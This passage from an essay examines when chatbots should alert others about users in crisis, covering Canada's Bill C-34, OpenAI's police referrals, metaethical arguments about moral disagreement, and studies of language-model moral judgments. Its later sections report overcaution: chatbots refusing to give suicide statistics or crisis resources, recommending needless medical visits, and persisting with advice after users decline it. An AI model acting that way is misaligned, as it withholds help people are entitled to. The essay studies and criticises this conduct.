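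Canada's Bill C-34, which is not yet law, goes further. Under the text published by the Parliament of Canada, a chatbot would have to interrupt the conversation immediately if a user expressed suicidal thoughts, an intention to harm themselves or an intention to kill or seriously injure someone. It would then have to direct the user to a suitable crisis service that is open at that moment and lets them talk to a human. The threshold is very low, since any expression of suicidal thoughts is enough, but the user loses little privacy because nobody else learns what they said. The interruption could still do harm, because some people at risk prefer a chatbot that keeps talking, and an abrupt stop could feel like a rejection.

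The bill would require companies to tell a new regulator what criteria they use, "if any," for notifying the police about threats to others, and to report how many notifications they made, to which agencies and in what circumstances. It wouldn't require them to notify the police. Geist (2026) credits the government with resisting pressure for such a rule after Tumbler Ridge. The reporting requirements are close to the transparency Geist had asked for in March.

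*Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk*, from the Canadian advocacy group Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms, argues that the bill will increase police reports anyway. The group expects companies facing unclear duties and penalties of up to 3 percent of global revenue to monitor more and disclose more to be safe. This is a reasonable worry, partly because the bill lets the government use regulations to add measures for users in crisis. But a company could meet the duties written into the bill by interrupting the conversation, and also calling the police would not help it comply with them.

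Department of Justice Canada's review, *Bill C-34* (2026), lists equality and protection against unreasonable searches among the rights the bill engages. CityNews' *Experts cite child suicide, trafficking* (2026) reports that a House of Commons committee was still hearing witnesses in mid-November. The bill still has to pass both houses.

### What company records leave out

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026 but gave no breakdown, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026). If that pace continues, OpenAI will make over 800 referrals a year, compared with the 15 to 30 that the Wall Street Journal reported. OpenAI may have lowered its threshold, improved its detectors or gained more violent users, but the total isn't enough to tell which. Brian Fishman, who heads OpenAI's policy on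 strategic risks, told a British public inquiry that experts on its legal team make the judgment calls, according to HeadTopics' *Southport Inquiry*.

Rijo (2026) notes in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that regular reports will start in early 2027. To be useful, they would need to include how many accounts reviewers considered but decided not to refer, and what the police found. Two hundred referrals would suggest a low threshold if reviewers had considered 220 difficult cases, and a high one if they had considered 20,000. Bill C-34 would help only a little with the missing case counts, because it asks for the number of notifications, not the number of cases that companies considered. It would also keep the circumstances of each notification out of the public version. Trusted Contact messages wouldn't count as police notifications.

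Lawsuits reveal some of what companies don't publish, but courts see many more missed dangers than needless alerts because people sue when someone has died or suffered. KERA News counts at least 75 suits against AI developers over harm from chatbots. Capriel (2026) reports in *British Columbia Says OpenAI Shooting Suit Must Stay In US* that the province argues its case belongs in California partly because the chat logs and OpenAI's records of its internal review are in the United States. Those review records could show what the staff knew in June 2025, but not how many similar accounts belonged to people who never hurt anyone.

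Disclosing records also reduces privacy. OpenAI is challenging an order from British Columbia's privacy commissioner to hand over documents about the shooter's interactions with ChatGPT, according to CityNews' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). On December 3, a federal judge in California ordered the release of her conversations with limited redactions. CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that OpenAI had failed to show that an American law protecting electronic communications applies to ChatGPT. Conversations with AI don't yet have the legal protection Altman wants, so a company that promises not to alert a user's family may still have to give the conversation to a court.

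Evidence is hardest to collect on cases in which nobody sent an alert. If reviewers dismiss a conversation and the user later dies, OpenAI may never find out, because a death certificate doesn't mention a ChatGPT account. Researchers could match dismissed cases to death records, but they would have to identify people whom the company had decided to leave alone. Alerts that are sent are also hard to evaluate. A father who gets a Trusted Contact message and finds his daughter at home watching television can't tell whether she had been about to attempt suicide.

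## Does the disagreement rule out one correct machine ethics?

OpenAI has changed its rules for alerts more than once, while its staff pushed for more police referrals and its lawyers argued for privacy. Many people conclude from disagreements like these that no set of moral rules could be the correct one for every chatbot. Their argument has four steps:

1. People and cultures disagree about moral questions, including when a system should override someone's privacy.
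2. Some of this disagreement would remain even if everyone knew all the facts and reasoned clearly.
3. The best explanation is that no moral truth exists independently of people's attitudes.
4. So no single machine ethics is correct.

The philosopher J. L. Mackie published the best-known argument of this kind in 1977 and called it the argument from relativity. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) recounts, Mackie started from the variation in moral codes between societies, periods and social classes. He thought different ways of life explain this variation better than the idea that everyone perceives the same objective values but most people perceive them badly. In his example, people approve of monogamy because they live monogamously, not the other way round.

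Mackie concluded that there are no objective values. Gilbert Harman and David Wong use disagreement to defend relativism instead. In *Moral relativism*, Wong (1998) defines relativism as the view that no single morality is true or most justified.

People clearly disagree about morality, but relativists often start from the stronger claim that the disagreements between societies are deep, widespread and much more significant than the agreements. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004) calls this claim descriptive moral relativism, and it is less certain. For example, people in eight countries positioned a self-driving car in almost the same way. The philosopher Donald Davidson argued that people can disagree only if they also agree about a great deal. If a foreign community seemed to have hundreds of false beliefs about trees, we would suspect that we had mistranslated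 its word for "tree."

Ruth and Daniel likewise agree on what a secret is, and they agree that exposing one does harm and that missing a real danger is worse. But the bold claim isn't necessary, because one deep disagreement about alerts is enough to raise the question of whether both sides can be right.

### How much of the disagreement is about values

People with the same values can reach different verdicts if they differ over the probability of danger or the facts of the situation, and a poll of their verdicts may not show why they differ. Suppose everyone polled has Daniel's threshold of 10 percent, but half of them put the chance of danger at 5 percent and half at 15. The poll splits evenly even though nobody disagrees about values. People can also reach the same verdict despite having different values. If Ruth puts the chance of danger at 0.5 percent and Daniel puts it at 4 percent,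 both stay silent, even though their ratios differ by a factor of 11.

Much of the variation that researchers have measured could reflect different circumstances or beliefs about the facts rather than different values. Chinese participants who accepted pandemic apps lived in a country where people needed health codes to travel. Many of those who wouldn't push a man off a cliff doubted that doing so would save anyone. Someone who opposes alerts may believe that they lead to harmful hospital stays.

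The claim that people would still disagree if they had full information is, taken literally, false of Ruth and Daniel. Full information would include whether the user is in danger, and both would alert if they knew she was and stay silent if they knew she wasn't. Their different ratios affect their decisions only because they don't know. The claim must therefore mean that people would still disagree if they had the same evidence, agreed on the probability and reasoned without mistakes. Ruth and Daniel may well fit that description, since they already agree on the 4 percent.

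Someone who believes that a confidant must never reveal a secret would refuse to alert anyone even if she were certain of the danger. Disagreements about absolute rules like this can persist even when everyone has full information, so they are more likely to be fundamental than disagreements about how much weight to give each value. Few participants in the experiments on sacrifice seem to have held such absolute rules, though.

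Some realists reply that people in moral disputes share the same values. *The Argument From Moral Disagreement* (2023), a dissertation from the University of Notre Dame, attributes this reply to C. D. Meyers and rejects it. The reply wouldn't help much with alerts, because two people can hold the same values but weigh them differently. Enoch (2008), in *How is Moral Disagreement a Problem for Realism?*, defends realism but finds it very hard to believe that getting the facts right would end all moral disagreement. He doubts, for example, that teaching a Nazi about the physiology of pain would lead him to join the human rights movement.

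### Whether it would survive reflection

The philosophers John Doris and Alexandra Plakias think at least one documented disagreement is fundamental. They rely on the psychologists Dov Cohen and Richard Nisbett, who studied why some kinds of violence are more common among white people in the American South than in the North. Cohen and Nisbett attribute this to a culture of honor, which permits a harsh response even to a minor insult. Many early settlers in the South came from herding communities in places such as Scotland, where a reputation for violent retaliation helped a man keep his cattle. Doris and Plakias argue that Northerners and Southerners could disagree about such a response without disagreeing about any nonmoral fact, and that no obvious bias explains the difference.

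Doris and Plakias admit that this conclusion is tentative, because nobody has checked whether the difference would survive if people in both regions systematically examined their moral views and tried to make them coherent. The realist David Brink counts doing so as part of reasoning well. *What Should Realists Say About Honor Cultures?* disputes Cohen and Nisbett's explanation and describes honor as a system for regulating competition over prestige. On this account, honor norms differ radically from liberal ones, which supports Doris and Plakias's argument. But the principles of honor also remain appealing and seem plausible in some settings, and the article argues that this supports pluralism rather than the denial of moral truth.

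Michele Moody-Adams doubts that studies of other cultures can establish fundamental disagreement. Feleppa (2000), in *Book Review*, summarizes the case she makes in *Fieldwork in Familiar Places*. She argues that anthropologists have often relied on a few informants and overlooked people in subordinate groups. Different anthropologists describe the same society in conflicting ways. They also exaggerate the contrast with the West, where many people hold similar views. And a dispute that nobody has resolved may still be resolvable. In her view, slavery was accepted for so long because its defenders chose not to know, or refused to admit that what they knew mattered morally, and not because they were unable to see that it was unjust.

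The research on privacy supports her point about cultures. Carroll and colleagues found the same four groups in every country they studied, so there is no single Australian view of privacy. But two Australians who share laws, schools and newspapers can still disagree about privacy, and it is harder to attribute their disagreement to different circumstances. If her doubts about the evidence are right, these studies can't show that a disagreement is fundamental, but they can't rule it out either.

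People who have thought about a question for years may be a better test. Decision theorists stipulate every probability and outcome in their examples and check one another's proofs. They still disagree about whether a rational person may give extra weight to bad outcomes, so missing information can't be the reason. Derek Parfit thought it was too early to draw conclusions from disagreement among moral philosophers, because people have only recently pursued ethics without religious constraints. He may be right, but nobody can yet test whether more time would reduce the disagreement. Some disagreement about weights, risk and rules would probably survive reflection, although no survey has shown this.

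### Whether moral truth fits the evidence

If some disagreement would remain, realists need an alternative to Mackie's explanation of it. Enoch offers several: moral questions are complicated, people reason badly, and some are better than others at imagining themselves in another person's position.

Enoch especially emphasizes self-interest. Peter Singer and Peter Unger argue that people in rich countries should give almost all their money to famine relief. If they are right, it's easy to see why hardly anyone agrees, because people who did would have to give up nearly everything or think of themselves as terrible people. Interests can also explain why people disagree more about morality than about particle physics, where most have little at stake. When a scientific question does affect people's interests, as evolution affects some religious institutions, they disagree more. Enoch adds that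 it would be surprising if the American South had condemned slavery while the North defended it.

Companies' and voters' opinions about alerts probably reflect their interests too, but interests don't explain the disagreements that matter most here. The participants who judged whether Bob should destroy a missile had nothing to gain from either answer, and neither Ruth nor Daniel has a stake in the conversation they are assessing.

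A realist could appeal to differences in sympathy instead. Perhaps Daniel's brother once spent a week in a locked ward, and a friend of Ruth's died without telling anyone how she felt. Each would then have a vivid sense of one kind of error, but it's unclear which of them this biases. We could call Daniel's experience a distortion and Ruth's an insight only by assuming that her ratio is closer to the truth, which is what they disagree about.

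The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that Mackie's explanation is compatible with moral truth, since people could approve of monogamy because they practice it and also be right. At most, then, Mackie shows that we don't need moral truths to explain people's opinions. Harman argued more generally that we should not believe in moral facts, because they aren't needed to explain anything we observe. Enoch replies that explaining observations is not the only reason to believe in something. He argues that we can't sincerely deliberate about what to do without believing that there are moral truths. An engineer choosing between thresholds of 1 and 10 percent may feel this way, but needing to believe in moral truths doesn't show that there are any.

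Disagreement can still count against realism without refuting it. Suppose someone thinks that realism is 60 percent likely to be true. They would expect lasting disagreement about alerts with a probability of 70 percent if realism is true and 90 percent if it is false. When they learn that the disagreement lasts, their confidence in realism should fall to

(0.6 × 0.7) / (0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.9) ≈ 0.54

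These numbers are invented, but they illustrate Enoch's point that the argument's force depends heavily on how plausible realism was to begin with. Someone who started out 95 percent confident in realism would still be about 94 percent confident.

Realists also point out that scientists disagree, yet few people conclude that science has no truths to discover. Mackie answered that scientists disagree because their evidence is inadequate. Moral disagreement is different, because Ruth and Daniel can't say what observation would show that a missed danger is 99 times as bad as a false alarm rather than 9 times, whereas an astronomer can say what observation would settle a dispute.

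Philosophy makes it harder to argue that lasting disagreement among informed people shows there is no truth to find. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether free actions can be determined and whether numbers exist, and the moral realist Russ Shafer-Landau finds it implausible that such questions have no answers. Philosophers also disagree about moral realism itself, so the argument would imply that there is no truth about whether moral realism is false, which would undermine its own conclusion.

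The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two replies open to relativists. They can accept that relativism is itself true only within some frameworks, but then they can't say that realists are mistaken. Or they can argue that reasoning can settle disputes about the nature of morality even though it can't settle fundamental moral disputes, but the history of metaethics gives little sign that it can.

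Lasting disagreement may be a better reason for modesty than for relativism. Sarah McGrath argues that you don't know something if another person denies it and you have no more reason to think they are wrong than that you are. If Ruth considers Daniel as well informed and careful as she is, this principle implies that she doesn't know the right ratio is 99. There could still be a correct ratio that neither of them knows. Other philosophers think Ruth can reasonably stay confident. Their disagreement is a problem for McGrath, because her principle may then imply that nobody knows the principle itself is true.

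### From no objective truth to no single ethics

Even if no moral truth exists independently of people's attitudes, it doesn't follow that different machine ethics are correct in different places. If there are no moral truths at all, as Mackie thought, no machine ethics is correct anywhere. A company that adapts its chatbot to each country's norms would then be no more correct than one that uses the same rules everywhere.

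The correct rules also need not vary if moral truth depends on what societies value. David Copp holds that a moral code is justified for a society only if the society would be rationally required to choose it. Societies differ in their values, but he thinks they share the same basic needs, such as maintaining their population and cooperation across generations. Because those needs matter most, justified codes would be quite similar and would all promote survival, self-respect and friendship. If Copp is right, a chatbot might need nearly the same rules about suicide everywhere.

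Moral realism doesn't guarantee a single correct threshold. It could be objectively true that two conflicting practices are both permissible, just as it can be objectively true that either of two routes gets you home. So whether there is objective moral truth is a separate question from whether there is one correct machine ethics.

Arrogance may be a good reason not to impose a rule, but it is no evidence about whether the rule is correct. People sometimes infer that neither side can be simply right because it seems arrogant for engineers in San Francisco to decide how a family in Seoul should learn about a crisis. Enoch objects that this argument for relativism confuses reasons to act with reasons to believe. Relativism doesn't guarantee restraint either, because a society's own morality might require it to impose its rules on everyone else.

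### Four positions that people confuse

The strong version of a single machine ethics gives values the same weights everywhere, while the weak version requires only shared principles. Someone who says that the right time to alert "depends" could mean at least four things, and the table shows what each would imply for both versions.

| Position | Strong version | Weak version |
|---|---|---|
| One principle with different applications | Can survive | Survives |
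| Particularism | Fails | Survives only as rules of thumb |
| Pluralism with incomparable values | Fails where values are incomparable | Survives |
| Relativism | Fails unless every framework has the same weights | Depends on what people have agreed to (Harman); partly survives (Wong) |

People who accept a single principle that applies differently in different places can say that an alert is right in one country and wrong in another, and mean both statements as absolute truths. Suppose Ruth wants to maximize expected benefit, and in some country the police treat suicidal people roughly. If an alert there does half as much good and a false alarm four times as much harm, her threshold for alerting rises from 1 percent to 4 / (49.5 + 4), or about 7.5 percent. She would no longer alert at a 4 percent risk, though her values haven't changed.

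A single principle can fit the weak version without fitting the strong one. For example, "use the weights that the user would choose" is the same principle everywhere, but it gives different weights for different users.

Jonathan Dancy, a particularist, denies that morality depends on principles. He holds that a feature that counts for an action in one case can count against it in another. For example, a user's request for secrecy is normally a reason not to alert anyone, but if a violent partner is dictating her messages, the same request is a reason to get help. A defender of principles will say that a deeper principle, such as following the user's real wishes, explains both cases, but a particularist will expect that principle to have exceptions too.

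Particularists needn't be relativists. They can think that every conversation has a correct answer, but that no code could generate all the answers. If they're right, both versions of a single machine ethics fail, although principles such as "protect life" could still be useful reminders of what often matters. Particularism has a practical drawback, because users need a rule if they want to know beforehand what a chatbot will report. This is a good reason to adopt rules, but it doesn't show that particularism is false.

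Isaiah Berlin thought that values such as liberty and equality, or justice and mercy, are objective but can conflict, with no common measure to rank them. He called this view pluralism and denied that it was relativism.

Ruth Chang's work helps separate such conflicts from ties. Suppose alerting and staying silent seem equally good in some conversation. If they were exactly equal, any small improvement to the alert, such as slightly kinder wording, would make it better than silence. If it doesn't, the two options weren't equal. Chang argues that they may still be comparable because they are "on a par," which she considers a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal.

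Suppose every ratio from 9 to 99 is acceptable. Below a 1 percent chance of danger, all of these ratios favor silence, and above 10 percent, all favor an alert. In between, neither choice is wrong, so Ruth and Daniel could both be acting permissibly at 4 percent under one moral theory that is true for everyone.

Incomparability can allow a company to choose among ratios, but not to choose a new one for each conversation. Suppose a chatbot alerts about someone with a 2 percent chance of being in danger, then stays silent about someone with an 8 percent chance, and the stakes are the same. The alert makes sense only if the ratio is at least 49, and the silence only if it is at most 11.5, so no single ratio justifies both. Alerting about the second user and not the first would have been better by 0.06 × (B + C), whatever the ratio.

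Enoch doubts that realists can explain much disagreement this way. If it is indeterminate which ratio is right, then Ruth, who insists on 99, and Daniel, who insists on 9, are both wrong, so the realist has to explain two mistakes instead of one. This is a good objection to people who think their own ratio is the only correct one, but it doesn't apply to Ruth if she claims only that 99 is a reasonable choice.

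Relativists disagree about how far moral truth can vary. Harman holds that when we say someone ought to do something, we imply that they have reasons that motivate them to do it. He thinks these reasons usually come from an implicit agreement with other people. A chatbot hasn't joined any such agreement, so a judgment about what it ought to do would have to be about the company that runs it. The company's most obvious agreement with its users is the terms of service it wrote. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the general problem that when a few people hold great power over the rest, it may be prudent for the rest to agree, but it isn't obvious that their agreement has moral authority.

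Wong allows less variation. He thinks more than one morality can be true, but that human nature and the purposes of morality, which include cooperation and individual flourishing, rule out many. True moralities often share values but rank them differently. Wong distinguishes moralities centered on relationships from those centered on rights. A relationship-centered morality might favor telling the user's family, while a rights-centered one might leave that decision to the user. If both are true, the strong version fails, but the shared limits preserve part of the weak one.

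A relativist also has to say whose morality counts. A Korean student in Toronto might confide in an American chatbot, and a reviewer in Dublin might read the conversation. The student's religion and her country may also disagree. If the standards of whoever acts count, the company can use its own, which many users would find self-serving. If it is the judge's standards that count, the student and the reviewer could give opposite answers and both be right.

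Relativism also seems to make the disagreement disappear. If "the chatbot should alert" means it should by the speaker's standards, people with different standards can argue about it without contradicting each other. Relativists can answer that the two sides still disagree because they want incompatible things. Ordinary people's intuitions are mixed. In studies the encyclopedia cites, people were more likely to say only one side could be right when both sides shared a culture.

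Harman and Sharon Street have also used a theory of meaning to defend relativism. On this theory, we should interpret people so that as many of their beliefs as possible are true, within limits. Dogramaci (2021) criticizes their arguments and defends realism, arguing that on some of the most attractive theories of this kind, moral disagreement does not support relativism.

AI systems could one day take part in moral disagreements. In *Meta-ethics and AI*, Lu (2026) considers a system that works out its own moral principles, intends to follow them and revises them when it finds inconsistencies. Such a system might disagree with humans about most moral questions. Lu argues that this wouldn't make relativism true, because either side could be badly mistaken. Humans and the system might also come to agree, since both could test their views against reasons and counterexamples. But their agreement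 would be weak evidence of moral truth if the system had learned to reason from human writing.

Lu thinks current systems have no ethics of their own and only reflect the values of their designers and sometimes their users. That is debatable, but if it's right, to search for a correct machine ethics is to search for the rules people should give machines.

### Several thresholds under one true theory

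Even one correct set of weights can allow several alert thresholds. Suppose that Daniel's ratio of 9 is correct for everyone, and that morality permits a range of attitudes to risk. In Buchak's theory, let the risk function be r(p) = pᵃ, where a = 1 is risk-neutral and higher values are more cautious. An alert is then better than silence when the probability of danger is above

1 − [B / (B + C)]^(1/a)

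As before, with B equal to 9C, the threshold falls from 10 percent at a = 1 to about 5 percent at a = 2. If every attitude to risk in that range is morally permissible, a company may choose any threshold between the two. Every company would have to alert at 12 percent and stay silent at 4 percent, but at 7 percent one company could alert, another could stay silent, and both would act rightly. The weights are the same in every case, so even the strong version isn't ruled out, provided that it fixes the weights but not the attitude to risk.

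A range of risk attitudes can't explain every difference between thresholds. With Daniel's weights, someone would need a value of about 10.5 for *a* to reach Ruth's threshold of 1 percent. That person would treat a 90 percent chance of a benefit as worth only a third of having it for certain, which most people would call unreasonable. Permissible attitudes to risk might explain a twofold difference between thresholds, but not a tenfold one.

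Philosophers also dispute whether morality permits a range of thresholds when the risk falls on someone else. Snowden would maximize expected value, which permits only the 10 percent threshold. The range also narrows to almost nothing if a company treats thousands of conversations as one gamble.

### From what people prefer to what is right

Some people make the opposite mistake of treating agreement as proof of what is right. Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019), in *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles*, find this mistake in research on value alignment, the effort to make AI systems act on human values. They point out that "values" can mean either what people care about or what is ethically right. Observing people reveals what they care about, but observation alone can't show what is right.

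They call the mistake the naturalistic fallacy, as Grunwald did when he criticized the Moral Machine. In their version, a moral conclusion cannot validly follow from premises with no moral content. "Few people are honest, so dishonesty is ethical" is an obvious example of the mistake. "Most people want chatbots to report threats, so chatbots should report threats" is invalid for the same reason, though its conclusion is more appealing.

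A designer could close the gap by adding the premise that machines ought to reflect people's observed preferences and values. Kim and colleagues reject this premise because most people cheat a little and some societies have accepted slavery. They cite Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users. When some users sent it racist and misogynistic messages, it replied in kind, and Microsoft shut it down.

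A robotic wheelchair that learned from pedestrians did better and copied their habit of keeping to the right, but it succeeded because those pedestrians behaved well. Kim and colleagues suggest that the same method could have produced a "demon wheelchair" on a crowded New York street. A designer who picks polite pedestrians for a machine to copy relies on an ethical judgment that didn't come from observing them.

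Other researchers used data from the Moral Machine game to estimate how much people in different regions value different victims, which could guide the design of self-driving cars. If people in some region valued the lives of an ethnic minority less, a car built on their preferences would protect that minority less. The game didn't ask about ethnicity, but Kim and colleagues argue that leaving it out was itself an ethical choice. In their view, the resulting estimates neither describe the culture accurately nor provide an ethically justified set of values.

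Relying on experts doesn't avoid the problem. Anderson and Anderson trained a system on the judgments of professional ethicists. Kim and colleagues object that we can't know whether ethicists are reliable unless we have another way to know what is right, and that ethicists often disagree. The objection is fair, but it also applies to the three principles that Kim and colleagues prefer: generalization, utility maximization and respect for autonomy. Philosophers disagree about those too, and Kim and colleagues don't try to defend them in detail.

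Agreement can still be evidence of moral truth if that truth best explains it, but often something else explains it just as well. People in eight countries may agree about where a self-driving car should drive because nearly everyone who travels by road wants fewer deadly crashes. They would want that even if there were no moral truth about traffic.

Kim and colleagues still see a use for surveys. They propose that ethical principles should determine what must be true for an action to be right, and observation should then establish whether it is true. If respect for autonomy requires consent, for example, researchers can ask whether users understood that a chatbot might alert someone.

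A principle can also give a majority's preference moral weight. Someone might believe that people who must live under one rule should vote on it when they can't agree. If the vote sets the threshold at 5 percent, Ruth and Daniel may both have a reason to accept it, but the vote doesn't show that either of their own thresholds was wrong.

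## What an AI system should do while people disagree

Companies can't put off this question until people agree, because the language models they run already favor some values over others. *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models* suggests that training may build in trade-offs between caution and helpfulness without anyone stating them.

### The weights that models already have

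Models from different makers disagree, much as people do. *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026) classified the values behind the alternatives that people and models proposed for moral dilemmas. When the task was to give advice, protection was behind 22.7 percent of the alternatives from GPT-5, 11.3 percent of those from Claude 4.5 and 20 percent of those from people. Freedom was behind 7.3 percent of those from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 1.3 percent of those from Llama 3.3 and 6 percent of those from people.

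Language models also differ in their attitudes to risk. In *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026), greater risk generally made models more cautious but hardly changed Gemini's behavior. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) separates a model's assessment of a situation from the risk it then takes, using tasks that include clinical triage. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) found that most models tend to favor following rules, and that this tendency is stronger in larger models. It could matter a great deal if a chatbot's instructions mention confidentiality but not emergencies.

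In *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026) tested nine models in simulated jobs where the model had to act or hold back. In one job, a customer of a financial service wants a direct answer about how the company uses data, but the company has told the model to link to its privacy policy instead. Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost always gave the answer. Kimi K2.6 followed the company's instruction 85 to 90 percent of the time.

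Those two models behaved fairly consistently in that job, but most results were less stable. The researchers wrote five versions of each scenario that differed only in wording and ran each version 100 times at each of five levels of stakes. For eight of the nine models, rewording alone changed how often the model acted by more than 50 percentage points in at least one scenario. The largest change was 99 points. A company that only told such a model when to alert someone couldn't be confident that the model would respond the same way to two users in the same danger.

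Language also changes the answers that AI models give. In *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*, Li, Kang and De Bie (2026) asked 13 models whether the narrator was in the wrong in each of 847 personal conflicts from an English-language Reddit forum and 1,048 adapted from a Chinese collection. In one conflict, wealthy parents refuse to support their son's pregnant girlfriend unless she first takes a paternity test. One model condemned the parents in English but sided with them in Chinese.

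Nine of the models could also read a story in one language and reason in the other. On the Reddit stories, switching the language of the written reasoning changed the share of narrators a model condemned by 7.2 percentage points on average, and switching the language of the story changed it by 3.5. Models were generally more lenient in Chinese, but their Chinese reasoning was only about a quarter as long, so the leniency may come from less deliberation rather than different norms.

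Li and colleagues found that the models kept nearly the same ranking of moral concerns in both languages and changed mainly in how harshly they judged. They find this somewhat reassuring, but it is less reassuring for alerts, because a chatbot could keep its ranking and still alert much sooner in one language than in another. Ruth and Daniel, for example, both rank a missed danger above a false alarm, yet their thresholds differ tenfold.

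These shifts do not amount to cultural sensitivity. *One Model, Many Morals* (Farid, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 13 openly available models with judgments collected from speakers of six languages. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the models scored 0.75 in English, 0.62 in Chinese and 0.32 in Hindi. The best model appealed mainly to consequences in every language except Hindi, where it appealed mainly to duty. A Hindi speaker may therefore get a different answer than an English speaker would, but one that other Hindi speakers would not endorse. *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* (2026) compared nine languages and also found an odd pattern in Hindi, which drew the most permissive judgments. The quality of local institutions could not explain this result.

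In *MET*, Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026) object that many multilingual tests, including some that Farid and colleagues used, rely on direct translations of American stories. A Korean version of a story set at Thanksgiving may still prompt American assumptions. The objection is sound, but it doesn't explain the Hindi score, because that test used dilemmas written for each language.

Even in a single language, a model may have no fixed ranking of values. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, showed five models pairs of wrongs, such as a cruelty and a betrayal, and asked which was worse. They arranged the pairs into 60 sets, 12 for each model. In 36 sets, a single ranking fitted the model's more likely choices. The model followed a ranking at least 90 percent of the time in only 8 sets. Reversing the order of the two options changed the ranking,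 or whether there was one, in 26 of 30 comparisons.

When the researchers averaged each model's answers, four of the five seemed to have a clear ranking, with physical harm as the worst wrong and disloyalty as the least bad. That ranking matched none of the individual sets of answers. The models answered without reasoning first, and they might be more consistent if they could reason. Still, anyone who reads that a model "prioritizes care" should check whether this describes its individual decisions or only their average.

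### Caution and persistence

Two kinds of test come closer to the alert case, and the first looks at how readily chatbots warn users of danger. Guo, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that too much caution can harm people with anxiety or obsessive-compulsive disorder by reinforcing their fears. They put 21 health worries to three chatbots. In one, a user asks about rabies because a dog passed close by and they aren't sure whether it touched them. Gemini advised treating any skin exposed to saliva and contacting medical authorities right away.

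Gemini recommended a needless medical visit in 11 of its 21 answers, ChatGPT in 4 and Qwen in none. The sample is tiny, the models date from August 2025, and one of the paper's authors rated the answers. A second rater checked ten of them and agreed only moderately with the first across all the labels. But the gap between Gemini's 11 and Qwen's 0 is hard to explain by chance.

A cautious AI system can also withhold help. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (2026) describes a RAND study in which Gemini wouldn't say how many Americans die by suicide each year, and ChatGPT wouldn't name the best online resources for someone with suicidal thoughts. A person who is reluctant to call anyone might ask for those resources.

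The second kind of test measures how chatbots respond after a user declines their advice to seek outside help. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, 2026) reports on 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots from eight companies. The user disclosed suicidal thoughts, declined this advice up to ten times, and then changed the subject to medieval history.

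Every chatbot recommended outside help at first, but they differed widely in how long they persisted when the user refused. Claude Opus 5.5 almost always stopped recommending it after the first refusal, while Gemini 3.7 Flash continued through an average of 9.94 out of ten refusals. The seriousness of the disclosure mattered much less. Chatbots persisted through only 1.26 more refusals when the user expressed an intent to act than when they expressed a passive wish to be dead. If expected value guided these replies, the level of danger should have affected persistence more than which chatbot was replying.

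A model can be persistent without being attentive, though. The Claude models asked about the user's safety in nearly every reply after a refusal, while Gemini 3.7 Flash asked in only 0.7 percent of replies once the subject had changed. Newer versions persisted less than older ones in all five pairs that Nepal and colleagues compared, and the chatbots that gave up soonest presented themselves more often as the user's source of support. The researchers tested the models without the extra instructions that companies add, so consumer apps may behave differently.

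Nobody knows how persistent a chatbot should be. But when a user refuses to seek outside help, it can ask what is holding them back without reducing their privacy, and Ruth and Daniel could both support that. The answer might also show whether the user fears being a burden or fears the police. Of the 8,818 replies that urged a user to seek outside help after the user had refused, only 2 percent asked this question.

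### One rule for everyone

A company could replace these accidental policies with a deliberate one by setting a single alert threshold, say 10 percent, for every user. People would know in advance what to expect, and two users in the same danger would be treated the same. Because rewording can sway a model so much, the company would probably need a separately tested detector and human reviewers to enforce the threshold.

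But Ruth would then have to live by Daniel's weights. The rule would also leave out facts that both of them care about, such as whether the person receiving the alert is violent. Fixing the weights and letting the threshold vary with the facts would solve the second problem but not the first.

*Normative Moral Pluralism for AI* (Yaacov, 2025) criticizes systems that apply one moral theory to each decision. In one example, a care home resident with severe cognitive impairment is resisting essential treatment and endangering himself and others. A robot that only minimized harm might sedate him heavily, and one that only respected autonomy might hesitate to step in. Yaacov's robot gives minimal sedation, guides the resident gently and reassures him. That seems right, but a sensible consequentialist could reach the same response by counting fear and lost dignity as harms, so the example is better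 evidence against crude rules than against single theories.

### Votes and averages

Another approach is to ask people what they want and combine the answers. Suppose that three equally large groups want alert thresholds of 1, 10 and 40 percent. The median is 10 percent and the mean is

(1 + 10 + 40) / 3 = 17 percent

The median, 10 percent, would win a majority vote against any other threshold if each group likes a threshold less the further it moves from the group's own in either direction. The median is also hard to manipulate. If the third group claimed to want 100 percent instead of 40, the mean would rise to 37 percent, but the median would stay at 10.

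The mean also depends on whether people average thresholds or ratios of benefit to harm. Thresholds of 1, 10 and 40 percent have a mean of 17 percent. They correspond to ratios of 99, 9 and 1.5, which have a mean of 36.5, and that gives a threshold of 1 / 37.5, or about 2.7 percent. The opinions themselves provide no basis for choosing between the two methods. The median threshold is 10 percent with either method.

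Voting works less well when the choice isn't a number on a line. Suppose the groups must also decide who should hear about a crisis:

- The first group prefers a counselor, then a relative, then nobody.
- The second trusts family but not strangers, so it prefers a relative, then nobody, then a counselor.
- The third prefers nobody, but would choose a counselor over a relative.

Two of the three groups prefer a counselor to a relative, two prefer a relative to nobody, and two prefer nobody to a counselor. Whichever option the company chooses, two of the three groups will prefer the same alternative to it.

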